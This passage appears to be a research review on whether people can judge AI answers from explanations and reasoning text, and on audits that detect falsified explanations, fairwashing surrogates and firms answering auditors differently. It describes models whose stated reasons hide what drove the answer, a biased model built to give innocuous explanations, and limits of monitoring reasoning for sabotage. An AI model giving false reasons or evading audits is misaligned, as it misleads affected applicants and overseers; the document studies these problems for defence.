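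Showing people arguments for and against an answer led to the lowest false trust and the fewest accepted errors. People shown this format also accepted more right answers than the group with no explanation, so it did not simply make them suspicious of everything. The summaries also improved judgements of both right and wrong answers, though by smaller margins, even though Palod and colleagues say that only the arguments for and against did so.

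The advantage of two-sided arguments could easily be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with participants accepting 45 of 96 wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, and 52 of 96 when they saw the answer alone. If the format made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise about three times in ten, and more often after accounting for each participant giving several responses. On problems that participants said they could not solve, false trust was slightly lower with the full reasoning text (43.9%) than with the two-sided arguments (45.9%).

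Opposing arguments are also less useful when they list only possible mistakes. In the published example, the AI's answer was right, and the argument against it listed mistakes that someone might make in the calculation, such as using the wrong sign, without identifying one that the AI had made. A reader who cannot do the calculation learns where to look for a mistake but not whether there is one. Opposing arguments might be more useful to a loan officer, who could check a claim that the model had left out the applicant's savings.

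Participants judged answers less accurately when they said the reasoning text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer (55.8%) than when they said it had not (66.7%). When they said it had helped, they judged 86.7% of the answers to be correct, although only about half were. When they said it had not, they judged 35.6% to be correct. Unconvincing text may have led some participants to suspect that an answer was wrong.

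### Do people behave this way in real conversations?

Participants in all three experiments had to judge every answer, but people who use a chatbot at home or at work can accept an answer without considering whether it is right. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 answers from real conversations, together with the user's next message. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of those cases, and carried on without visibly questioning it in the rest.

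That percentage doesn't measure how often users detected wrong answers, because Biswas and Lin did not determine which answers were wrong. A user who carried on may have been right to do so. The records also don't show whether users searched the web or asked a colleague. They leave out the last answer in each conversation, because nobody replied to it, so the figures would not include an applicant who read a wrong explanation of why she was refused, believed it and closed the window.

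A language model sorted the replies into categories. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed. The conversations came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to their collection, and these people may not be typical users.

The study better shows how often real answers resemble the persuasive ones in the laboratory. Search software flagged about 32% of the answers as appealing to research, reports, experts or another outside authority, but correcting for its errors lowers the figure to about 21%. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a written web address, so users often saw appeals to authority without a source they could open. Fan and colleagues found that citations and statistics made wrong answers seem more trustworthy.

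Users were more likely to challenge an answer or ask for evidence when it appealed to an authority, after the researchers adjusted for topic, length and other factors. This is compatible with the laboratory result, although the two seem to conflict. A model may cite experts mainly on disputed questions, where users would argue anyway. Some users may also ask for a source because the answer mentioned one. Only an experiment that changed the answer's wording and kept the question the same could show which explanation is right.

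In conversations about technical problems, users were slightly more likely to ask for clarification or evidence when the answer was hedged, and less likely to dispute it. This fits the idea that a hesitant tone prompts people to check, though models probably also hedge more when a problem is hard.

In technical conversations, users can also protect themselves from a misleading explanation by testing the answer, which the experiments did not allow. A programmer can run the code a chatbot recommends and see it fail, however good the explanation was. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, Biswas and Lin identified the 10% in which users questioned the AI most. This group included 14.0% of the technical conversations and 5.2% of the conversations about writing.

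Users questioned 28.7% of answers on average, but at least 70% in the most sceptical tenth of conversations and far fewer in many others. After the researchers accounted for these differences, questioning one answer made users at most slightly more likely to question the next. Fan and colleagues likewise found that a wrong answer to one question had no detectable effect on trust in the next answer, although their participants never learned which answers were wrong.

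Real users who doubt a chatbot's answer can ask "Are you sure?", which the people in the experiments could not do. But the system that produced the answer can then reply with another fluent argument. None of the three experiments tested what happens after that.

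## Whether people can read a model's process from its reasoning text

A user who doubts a model's answer can read its reasoning text instead of asking for another argument. Cue tests show that this text can leave out what changed the answer. Even if it left nothing out, readers would have to work out which sentences affected the answer. A loan officer may read twenty sentences about an application and assume that the one about income led the model to recommend refusal, when it would have done so without that sentence. She can make this mistake even if nobody shaped the text to deceive her.

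### Picking the sentence that mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences influenced later ones. To find out for themselves, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence from a reasoning text, kept the others, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version had a different meaning, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. Formally, sentence c influences sentence t if

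M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

Here q is the problem, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ are the sentences before t, M is the sentence the model writes next, and ≉ means the two versions differ in meaning. The researchers turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words, so only the deletion could change the result. A second language model scored how similar the two versions were, and the researchers used only the clear cases.

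DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote the reasoning texts while solving 15 school maths problems. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Every question showed the text up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which influenced the target. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin if the influential sentence were missing.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly distance. The target was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options were:

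- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer was C, although B looks like the natural choice because it contains the figure in the target. Without C, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find".

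Participants got 29% of the 4,000 responses right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. Scores did not vary detectably with education, experience with AI or time spent on a question.

Combining people's answers helped only a little. At least half of the participants chose the same sentence on 25 of the questions, and that sentence was right 40% of the time (42% according to the paper's summary). That is about ten correct answers, compared with six expected by chance. Chance alone would produce ten or more about 7% of the time.

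Within that average, people were right on 37.8% of the questions about DeepSeek-R1's texts but only 20.9% of those about Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. This gap suggests that some texts are easier to follow than others, although Levy and colleagues call the failure universal. The gap could also come from the particular questions, since there were only about 25 for each model.

### What deletion can miss

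Deleting one sentence has no effect if the model can find the same information elsewhere. The sprint question already gives the length of each sprint, so the model could do without the restatement in B.

In another problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20. In the target sentence, the model multiplies 4 by 20. Most participants chose an earlier sentence that gave the "four times" fact, and the test marked them wrong. They were right that the calculation needed the fact, but the model had repeated it in the sentence just before the target, so deleting the earlier copy changed nothing.

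*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a test that could catch some of these cases. The test measures how much a step affects the answer, first with the earlier steps intact and then with their numbers slightly changed. A step that seems redundant in the first condition may matter in the second, because the model can no longer get the right figure from an earlier line.

Some of the influential sentences were filler, like C in the sprint question. In a problem about discounted glasses, the model wrote "Wait, is that right?" after calculating the price, but when the opening "Okay, let's see" was deleted, it went on to state the total instead. Few readers would guess that such a phrase affects whether a model checks its work. Levy and colleagues conclude that these models use language by different rules from people.

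However, their test measures influence on the next sentence, not on the final answer. Deleting the filler in the sprint question made the model plan before restating a figure, but it may still have calculated that James runs 540 metres a week. A reader can follow that multiplication without knowing which phrase led the model to restate the length of a sprint. The low scores are therefore better evidence that people can't tell what prompted each sentence than that they can't follow the calculation.

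The researchers chose easy arithmetic so that participants could concentrate on the links between sentences. But the models solved every problem, and reasoning text seems to matter most on tasks that a model can't complete without it. With harder problems, the important sentences might be easier to recognise, or readers might not understand the text at all.

### Measuring a step by its effect on the answer

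Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure how much each step changes the model's chance of reaching its final answer. They call this the step's advantage:

advantage = P(same final answer, after the step) − P(same final answer, before the step)

To estimate how a reasoning step affects the answer, researchers stop the text just before the step, have the model finish it 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. They then do the same from just after the step. In one geometry problem, a remark about a possible error in the problem setup left the chance of reaching that answer unchanged. A similar remark about the position of one point exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

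Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it very probably changes the chance by more than ten percentage points. Only 1.8% of the steps in their main test were consequential. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often settle on an answer in a single step.

Du and colleagues used language models, not people, as judges. Each judge read the problem, the correct answer and the whole response, then rated each step. Some judges had only instructions, while others, called critics, had first trained on measured examples. On the paper's main measure, the best untrained judge scored about three times what chance would give, but only a ninth of what repeating the measurement would give.

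The critics did much better on responses that ended in a wrong answer. In those responses, 55–60% of the steps they rated in the top 0.5% for importance were consequential, compared with only 8–16% in responses that ended in a right answer. Picking steps at random would have given about 2%.

Du and colleagues suggest two reasons. In wrong responses, the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer, because the model seemed to make up an answer at the end instead of working towards it. A critic can learn to flag that step without understanding the rest. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to recognise than the step that makes a solution work. The critics also had the correct answer, which a human supervisor would usually lack, so they could compare the response with it and look for where the response went wrong.

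The pattern also depends on how importance is defined. When Du and colleagues measured how much a step changed the probability of a correct answer, instead of the probability of the model's own answer, the critics did at least as well on right responses as on wrong ones, relative to chance, though they did worse overall. The results therefore don't show that a model's errors are generally easy to trace.

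Advantage can also miss important steps, because a step can be logically necessary and still score zero. Suppose a model would recommend refusing a loan in 49 of 50 continuations before it has mentioned the applicant's income. A sentence about income can then raise the chance of refusal by at most two percentage points, even if the model needs the figure to work out what the applicant can afford. If a loan officer named income as the reason, this measure would count the explanation as wrong even though the model used income in its calculation.

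### Predicting the answer to a changed question

A reader may care more about what a model will do next than about how it reached one answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether explanations help people make that prediction. Their 28 volunteers were all students, and most used language models frequently. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the altered one. They guessed first without an explanation, then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, which was either step-by-step reasoning or a justification written afterwards.

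One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, partly because the two have different shapes and weights. The altered question was whether they could if someone modified the Oscars to match the pins' size, shape and weight.

| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
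| Replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Strengthened or weakened a word such as "all" | 82% | 84% |
| Changed an assumption, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% |
| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The percentage for each type of change is based on 100 questions, for a total of 700 in each condition. If the two sets of guesses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −3 to +7 points. The interval may be narrower because the same people made both sets, but Hong and Roth report no significance test. Participants guessed first without explanations and then with them, so practice could also account for some of the gain.

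Confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than accuracy did. When an assumption changed, people who had read the explanation still did worse than chance. Some explanations didn't mention the condition that had changed.

Language models asked to make the same predictions appeared to benefit much more from the explanations. Accuracy rose by about 15 points on average for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. But these models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers had to choose yes or no. In one condition, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 36% to 66%, mainly because it guessed on 77% of the questions instead of 44%. When it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 81% to 85%, so the overall gain is weak evidence of how much explanations help people.

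### Why prediction is different from tracing a process

People can sometimes predict what a model would answer if the input changed without knowing which information or steps produced the answer it gave. Reasoning text can help with these predictions if it states a rule that the model applies to other questions, even if the rule played no part in the original answer.

Hong and Roth's volunteers used explanations in this way. One read that a government programme provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and inferred that GPT-4 would answer that few American pupils are guaranteed lunch at school. The volunteer needed to know what the model treats as true, but not which sentences of the explanation influenced which others. The same method can fail when a detail is persuasive but irrelevant. Another volunteer read a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred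 that GPT-4 would answer that police officers are in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that distracted the reader.

A false reason can still predict a model's decisions well, just as a surrogate can have high fidelity but give the wrong cause. If a model's reasoning text gives low income as the reason for refusing people, but the model actually refuses everyone from one poor district, an officer who believes the text will predict most decisions in that district correctly. The officer will, however, wrongly expect the model to accept a well-paid applicant who lives there.

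Researchers disagree about whether better prediction is evidence of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses it as a measure of faithfulness, comparing how accurately language models make predictions with and without the explanation, on questions chosen so that a faithful explanation should help. Hong and Roth don't claim that better prediction shows faithfulness, and they point out that an explanation can improve prediction even if the model composed it after reaching its answer. The loan example supports their caution, although carefully chosen questions, such as one about a well-paid applicant from the district, would show that the stated reason was false.

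A person can also know something true about a model's process that doesn't help her predict its answers. For example, knowing that "let me break this down" triggered the next line of the model's calculation about James won't help her predict the answer if James runs four sprints.

### What a supervisor can learn by reading

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) distinguishes three abilities: tracing how steps depend on each other, finding errors, and judging how far to trust the result. Levy and colleagues tested only the first. A supervisor who doesn't know which sentence led to which can still compare a stated income with the applicant's file or repeat a calculation.

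But a reader may stop looking for errors once she agrees with the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read reasoning with planted errors. When agreement and trust were higher, people detected fewer of the errors, which suggests that trust depended more on whether they agreed with the answer than on the quality of the reasoning. This is a correlation, so people may also have agreed because they had missed the error.

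The supervisor could better test whether the applicant's district affected the refusal by changing the district and running the file again. If she wants to predict later decisions, she could write down her predictions and compare them with what the model decides, because Hong and Roth's results suggest her confidence may be a bad guide to her accuracy.

Checking reasoning text for signs of misconduct requires less than tracing how one sentence led to another. A monitor that finds a plan to sabotage a task has reason to intervene even if it can't tell which earlier sentence led to the plan. Levy and colleagues' result therefore doesn't undermine Korbak and colleagues' case for monitoring. But the monitor may misjudge whether a suspicious sentence affected the action, for example when the idea of falsifying a figure comes up in the reasoning and then seems to be dropped.

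Some reasoning texts contain no consequential step. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 moral questions, with and without a remark that an expert thought the person in the story was not in the wrong. The share of responses with at least one consequential step was 58% without the remark and 15% with it. In their published example, the model was almost certain from the first step to give the expert's answer, but it still weighed arguments on both sides.

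## Checks that do not depend on the user's eye

Le Merrer and Trédan proved that someone who receives one decision and one explanation cannot detect a false explanation that fits their own case, however carefully they read it. An auditor can compare many people's decisions and may be able to make the company cooperate.

### Comparing a surrogate's mistakes across groups

Suppose a group of applicants suspects a bank of discriminating against women. They give an auditor their files and the decisions they received, and the bank supplies surrogate rules to explain its model. The auditor can run the rules on every file but has no access to the model. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) developed FRAUD-Detect, a test for this situation.

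A simpler test would compare approval gaps. If the bank approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women, an auditor might expect honest rules to show the same 20-point gap. But Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that the gap can shrink without anyone intending it. When the surrogate makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups, it loses

lost gap = model's gap × (1 + F − T)

The surrogate approves a share T of the people the model approved and a share F of the people the model refused. If T is 90% and F is 10%, the rules lose 4 of the 20 points.

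The paper concludes that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing while the model is unfair. This stretches the term to include unintentional cases. It also isn't true of every surrogate, since one with perfect fidelity shows the model's full gap between the two groups, and one that errs differently in each group could do so too. But an auditor can't treat a smaller gap in the surrogate as proof of dishonesty.

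FRAUD-Detect looks at which people the surrogate gets wrong. To hide the gap, a forger has to make the rules more generous to women than the model was, or harsher to men. In this invented example, the bank has equal numbers of male and female applicants:

| | Honest rules, men | Honest rules, women | Forged rules, men | Forged rules, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the rules, among people the model approved | 90% | 90% | 85% | 95% |
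| Approved by the rules, among people the model refused | 10% | 10% | 10% | 25% |

The honest rules show a gap of 16 points and the forged ones a gap of 2. Their fidelity is similar, at 90% and 85%. FRAUD-Detect measures how far the rates for men differ from those for women, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

score = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here p stands for the men's rates and q for the women's, including the two rates in the table and the corresponding refusal rates. The honest rules score 0 and the forged rules score about 0.14. The auditor calls a surrogate forged if its score exceeds a threshold.

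Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tested this on three datasets, with four types of model and two types of surrogate. Scores rose as the forgery hid more of the gap. On the COMPAS data, for example, halving the gap in decision trees that imitated a random forest quadrupled the score. The increase varied between models and datasets, so a threshold that suits one bank may flag an honest competitor.

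A company that knows about the test can build its surrogate to stay under the threshold. For one COMPAS model with a gap of 21.4 points, a threshold of 0.2 allowed a high-fidelity surrogate with no gap. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the smallest achievable gap to 10.7 points. The paper describes the detector as robust, but the company could still hide half of the unfairness. The underlying weakness, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, is that the company already has all the information the detector uses. It can therefore run the test itself before submitting anything.

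An auditor with the data for this test can also measure the bank's approval gap directly, but FRAUD-Detect adds evidence that the explanation conceals the gap, which could matter in a dispute about false reasons. FRAUD-Detect can't check a letter to one applicant, because it needs a surrogate that covers the whole group. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues assume that an auditor can legally demand such a surrogate, but the right to an explanation in the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act is a right for individuals to have decisions about them explained.

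### Companies that answer auditors differently

Bordt and colleagues advised examiners to test a model directly and ignore the company's explanations. This works only if the company gives the examiner the same answers it gives its customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for adverts. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the adverts it found.

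A company may need to change very few answers. The minimum is the reduction in the gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group, the same formula as for a forged surrogate. If an auditor sends the files of 200 men and 200 women, and the bank's gap is one percentage point over the limit, changing two answers is enough.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the auditor collect her own set of cases with known right answers. A company that changes its answers to look fair will usually get more of these cases wrong. She has to keep the data secret, because a company that had the data could choose answers that look both fair and accurate.

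Tests on US census records and photographs of celebrities showed that manipulation could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. Further tests increased the number of cases to 5,000 and measured how much a company could hide without exceeding the auditor's limit on errors. The amount fell to zero when the model had to recognise smiles, but not in the other three tests reported. Recognising a smile is easy, so competent models have similar error rates and a few extra mistakes stand out. Loan defaults are much harder to predict, so a bank would probably have more room to hide a gap.

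Godinot and colleagues hide the auditor's questions instead. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of files, and the company commits to an answer for every one. The auditor looks up the answers for a random selection of files, using a cryptographic method that prevents the company from learning which ones she chose. She includes some files whose real answers from the company she already knows, perhaps from customers, and catches the company if it has altered any of those answers.

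The table gives the calculated chance that an auditor with 50 such files will catch a company that needs to hide half of its gap.

| Data and groups compared | Company knows the questions | Questions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit card customers, gender | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Twitter posts, language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

In the Twitter data, the smaller group makes up only 8% of the posts, so altering a few answers is enough to hide how that group is treated.

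Hiding the questions helps less than the table suggests if the company is willing to risk failing. In these calculations, the company removes its entire gap from the larger set of files, to be as sure as possible of passing whichever files the auditor selects. If it accepted roughly even odds of passing, it could remove only half the gap. By the same formula, the auditor would then be no more likely to catch the company than if the company had known the questions.

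Secrecy also doesn't help if the files are unrepresentative. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) finds that a company can make an unfair system look fair by choosing the audit sample, and that larger samples are the most effective defence. Laberge and colleagues' attack on SHAP works the same way. Auditors can also be dishonest, and *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines what happens when one of several colludes with the company.

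A regulator would be the natural body to run these audits, since it could compel a company to take part. Godinot and colleagues write that EU laws, including the AI Act, increasingly require outside assessments of high-risk systems. But requiring an assessment doesn't by itself entitle the auditor to keep the questions secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that regulators currently have to notify a company before an audit, which gives it time to prepare. They call for continuous audits because the company can also change its model again afterwards.

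### Proof that an explanation came from the model

In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) offer a check that an applicant could run on her own letter. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one model without revealing the model. Each applicant then receives a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation followed agreed rules without revealing its numbers. The applicant's software can verify the proof without seeing the model.

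If the proof is valid, the bank used the committed model for both the decision and the explanation, and ran LIME correctly with the agreed settings. LIME depends on random samples, so a dishonest bank could otherwise rerun it until the result was convenient. ExpProof prevents this by generating the samples from two random numbers, one that the bank commits to in advance and one that the applicant supplies.

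This prevents a service from deciding with one model and explaining another, a trick that Le Merrer and Trédan describe. The applicant also does not have to compare many explanations for consistency.

Producing a proof for standard LIME took at most about a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors, and verifying it took at most 0.12 seconds. Producing a proof for a version of LIME that first searches for the nearest case with the opposite decision took almost five minutes. These times are for very small models, such as neural networks with two layers of 16 units. A bank's model could be many times larger, and its proofs would take longer.

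A correctly calculated explanation can still mislead. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could train a biased model to give innocuous explanations and then commit to that model. Slack and colleagues' combined model, which answers LIME's artificial queries harmlessly, seems to be such a model. A bank could commit to the whole combination and run LIME honestly, and the applicant would receive a false explanation with a valid proof that it was calculated correctly. Detecting this would require evidence of how the bank built the model. Other researchers have developed proofs of training, but ExpProof doesn't include one.

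The proof also can't make LIME more faithful, and it would offer little protection against a language model's made-up reasons. It might show that a particular model wrote a paragraph, but not that the paragraph describes how the model reached its answer. The GDPR, Article 86 and the US rules on credit refusals do not require lenders to provide such a proof, and a bank that wants to hide something has no reason to provide one voluntarily.

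### Training software to recognise altered explanations

In the film-review experiment, people barely distinguished honest labels from reversed ones. Schneider and colleagues also trained software to detect deception, using the film reviews and a set of scientific abstracts. They altered the highlighted explanations by removing chosen words or by randomly raising and lowering the importance scores.

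The first detector learned from examples that each contained a text, the model's decision and explanation, and a label indicating whether the decision and explanation were honest. It was right more than 90% of the time when the alterations were large, but rarely more than 60% of the time when they were very slight. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The detector often still did better than guessing when 32% of the training labels were wrong.

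A detector with 90% accuracy would produce many false alarms if altered explanations were rare. Suppose a bank sends 1,000 explanations and has altered 50. A detector that correctly classifies 90% of each kind would flag 45 altered explanations and 95 honest ones. These flags might help an auditor decide where to look, but a single flag wouldn't be enough to accuse the bank of altering that explanation.

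The labels are also hard to obtain, because someone has to know which decisions are right and what an honest explanation of the model would look like. The researchers knew because they had made the alterations themselves. A company might use a kind of alteration that the detector was not trained on.

A second approach, which needs no labels, is to train many models to imitate the company's decisions, 35 in the experiment, and explain each with the same method. If the company's explanations differ from the average much more than those of the imitations do, the auditor has reason to investigate. This reliably detected even small omissions, but it reliably detected random changes to the scores only once they ranged up to 80% in either direction. The auditor also has to guess what kind of model the company uses, and a poor guess makes honest explanations look unusual.

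The calculation squares each difference, so one important missing word is easier to detect than several minor ones. Leaving out a word with twice the usual importance adds four units to the total, while leaving out two ordinary words adds two. A bank could therefore hide a few weak signs of an applicant's district with less risk of detection than if it hid the district itself.

Some lies cannot be detected without knowledge of the subject. Schneider and colleagues imagine a system that always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and explains each answer with the features of the animal it names. Its answers and explanations are perfectly consistent, so only someone who knows what cats and dogs are could detect the lie.

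Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that give auditors access to the model. An auditor could then generate explanations and compare them with the ones customers received. The auditor would catch a company that had edited its explanations, but might not catch one that had altered the model to fool the explanation software.

### Tools that help people read

Warnings are the easiest way to help readers, but the evidence for them is weak. Neither Adebayo and colleagues' warning about misleading signals nor Lakkaraju and Bastani's warning about correlations reliably stopped people from trusting a flawed model. Anik and Bunt propose a warning about what training data can show, and Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, but neither idea has been tested.

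Interactive tools let readers investigate for themselves. Six of the law students did this with the bail model, and only one of them then trusted it. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a newer tool that applies this idea to the reasoning text of language models. ReasonDiag divides the text into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one depends on. It checks factual claims by searching the web, and it translates logical steps into formulas that a separate program can test. The screen shows suspected errors in red, with lines to the later steps that rely on them.

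In one trial, a mathematics student used these lines to trace a wrong answer to a subtraction in which the model had failed to borrow from the thousands. Another participant found a baseball statistic that the model had first qualified with "but I'm not sure" and later repeated as fact.

Chen and colleagues tested the error detection on 13 reasoning texts containing 1,171 checkable sentences. The tool found about 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. At those rates, a text with ten errors would get about eight correct flags and 18 false ones. GPT-5, when simply instructed to judge each sentence, found fewer errors (66%), but a larger share of its flags were correct (43%). The designers preferred to catch more errors because users can check each flag. A user who doesn't know the subject may struggle to check the flags, even though the tool shows the evidence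 for each.

Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two problems and rated it highly, with an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The paper concludes that the tool works better than reading plain text, but it had no comparison group that read plain text, and it reports ratings rather than counts of errors found. In other experiments, people felt more confident after reading explanations but were not much better at judging answers, so high ratings are weak evidence that the tool improves judgement.

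ReasonDiag also checks whether the steps are correct, which is different from whether they are faithful. If a loan officer's remark led a model to recommend refusal, but the model wrote a sound paragraph about the applicant's low income, the tool would have nothing to flag. Its connecting lines come from a language model's reading of the text, not from deleting sentences to see what changes, so they may show the sensible but wrong connections that people saw in Levy and colleagues' experiment.

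A chatbot's user or maker could run such a tool only if the reasoning text is available, and many products shorten or hide it. The EU rights to an explanation don't require a company to provide such a tool. A bank's loan officer might have the text and an hour to examine a difficult case, while the applicant would have only the letter.
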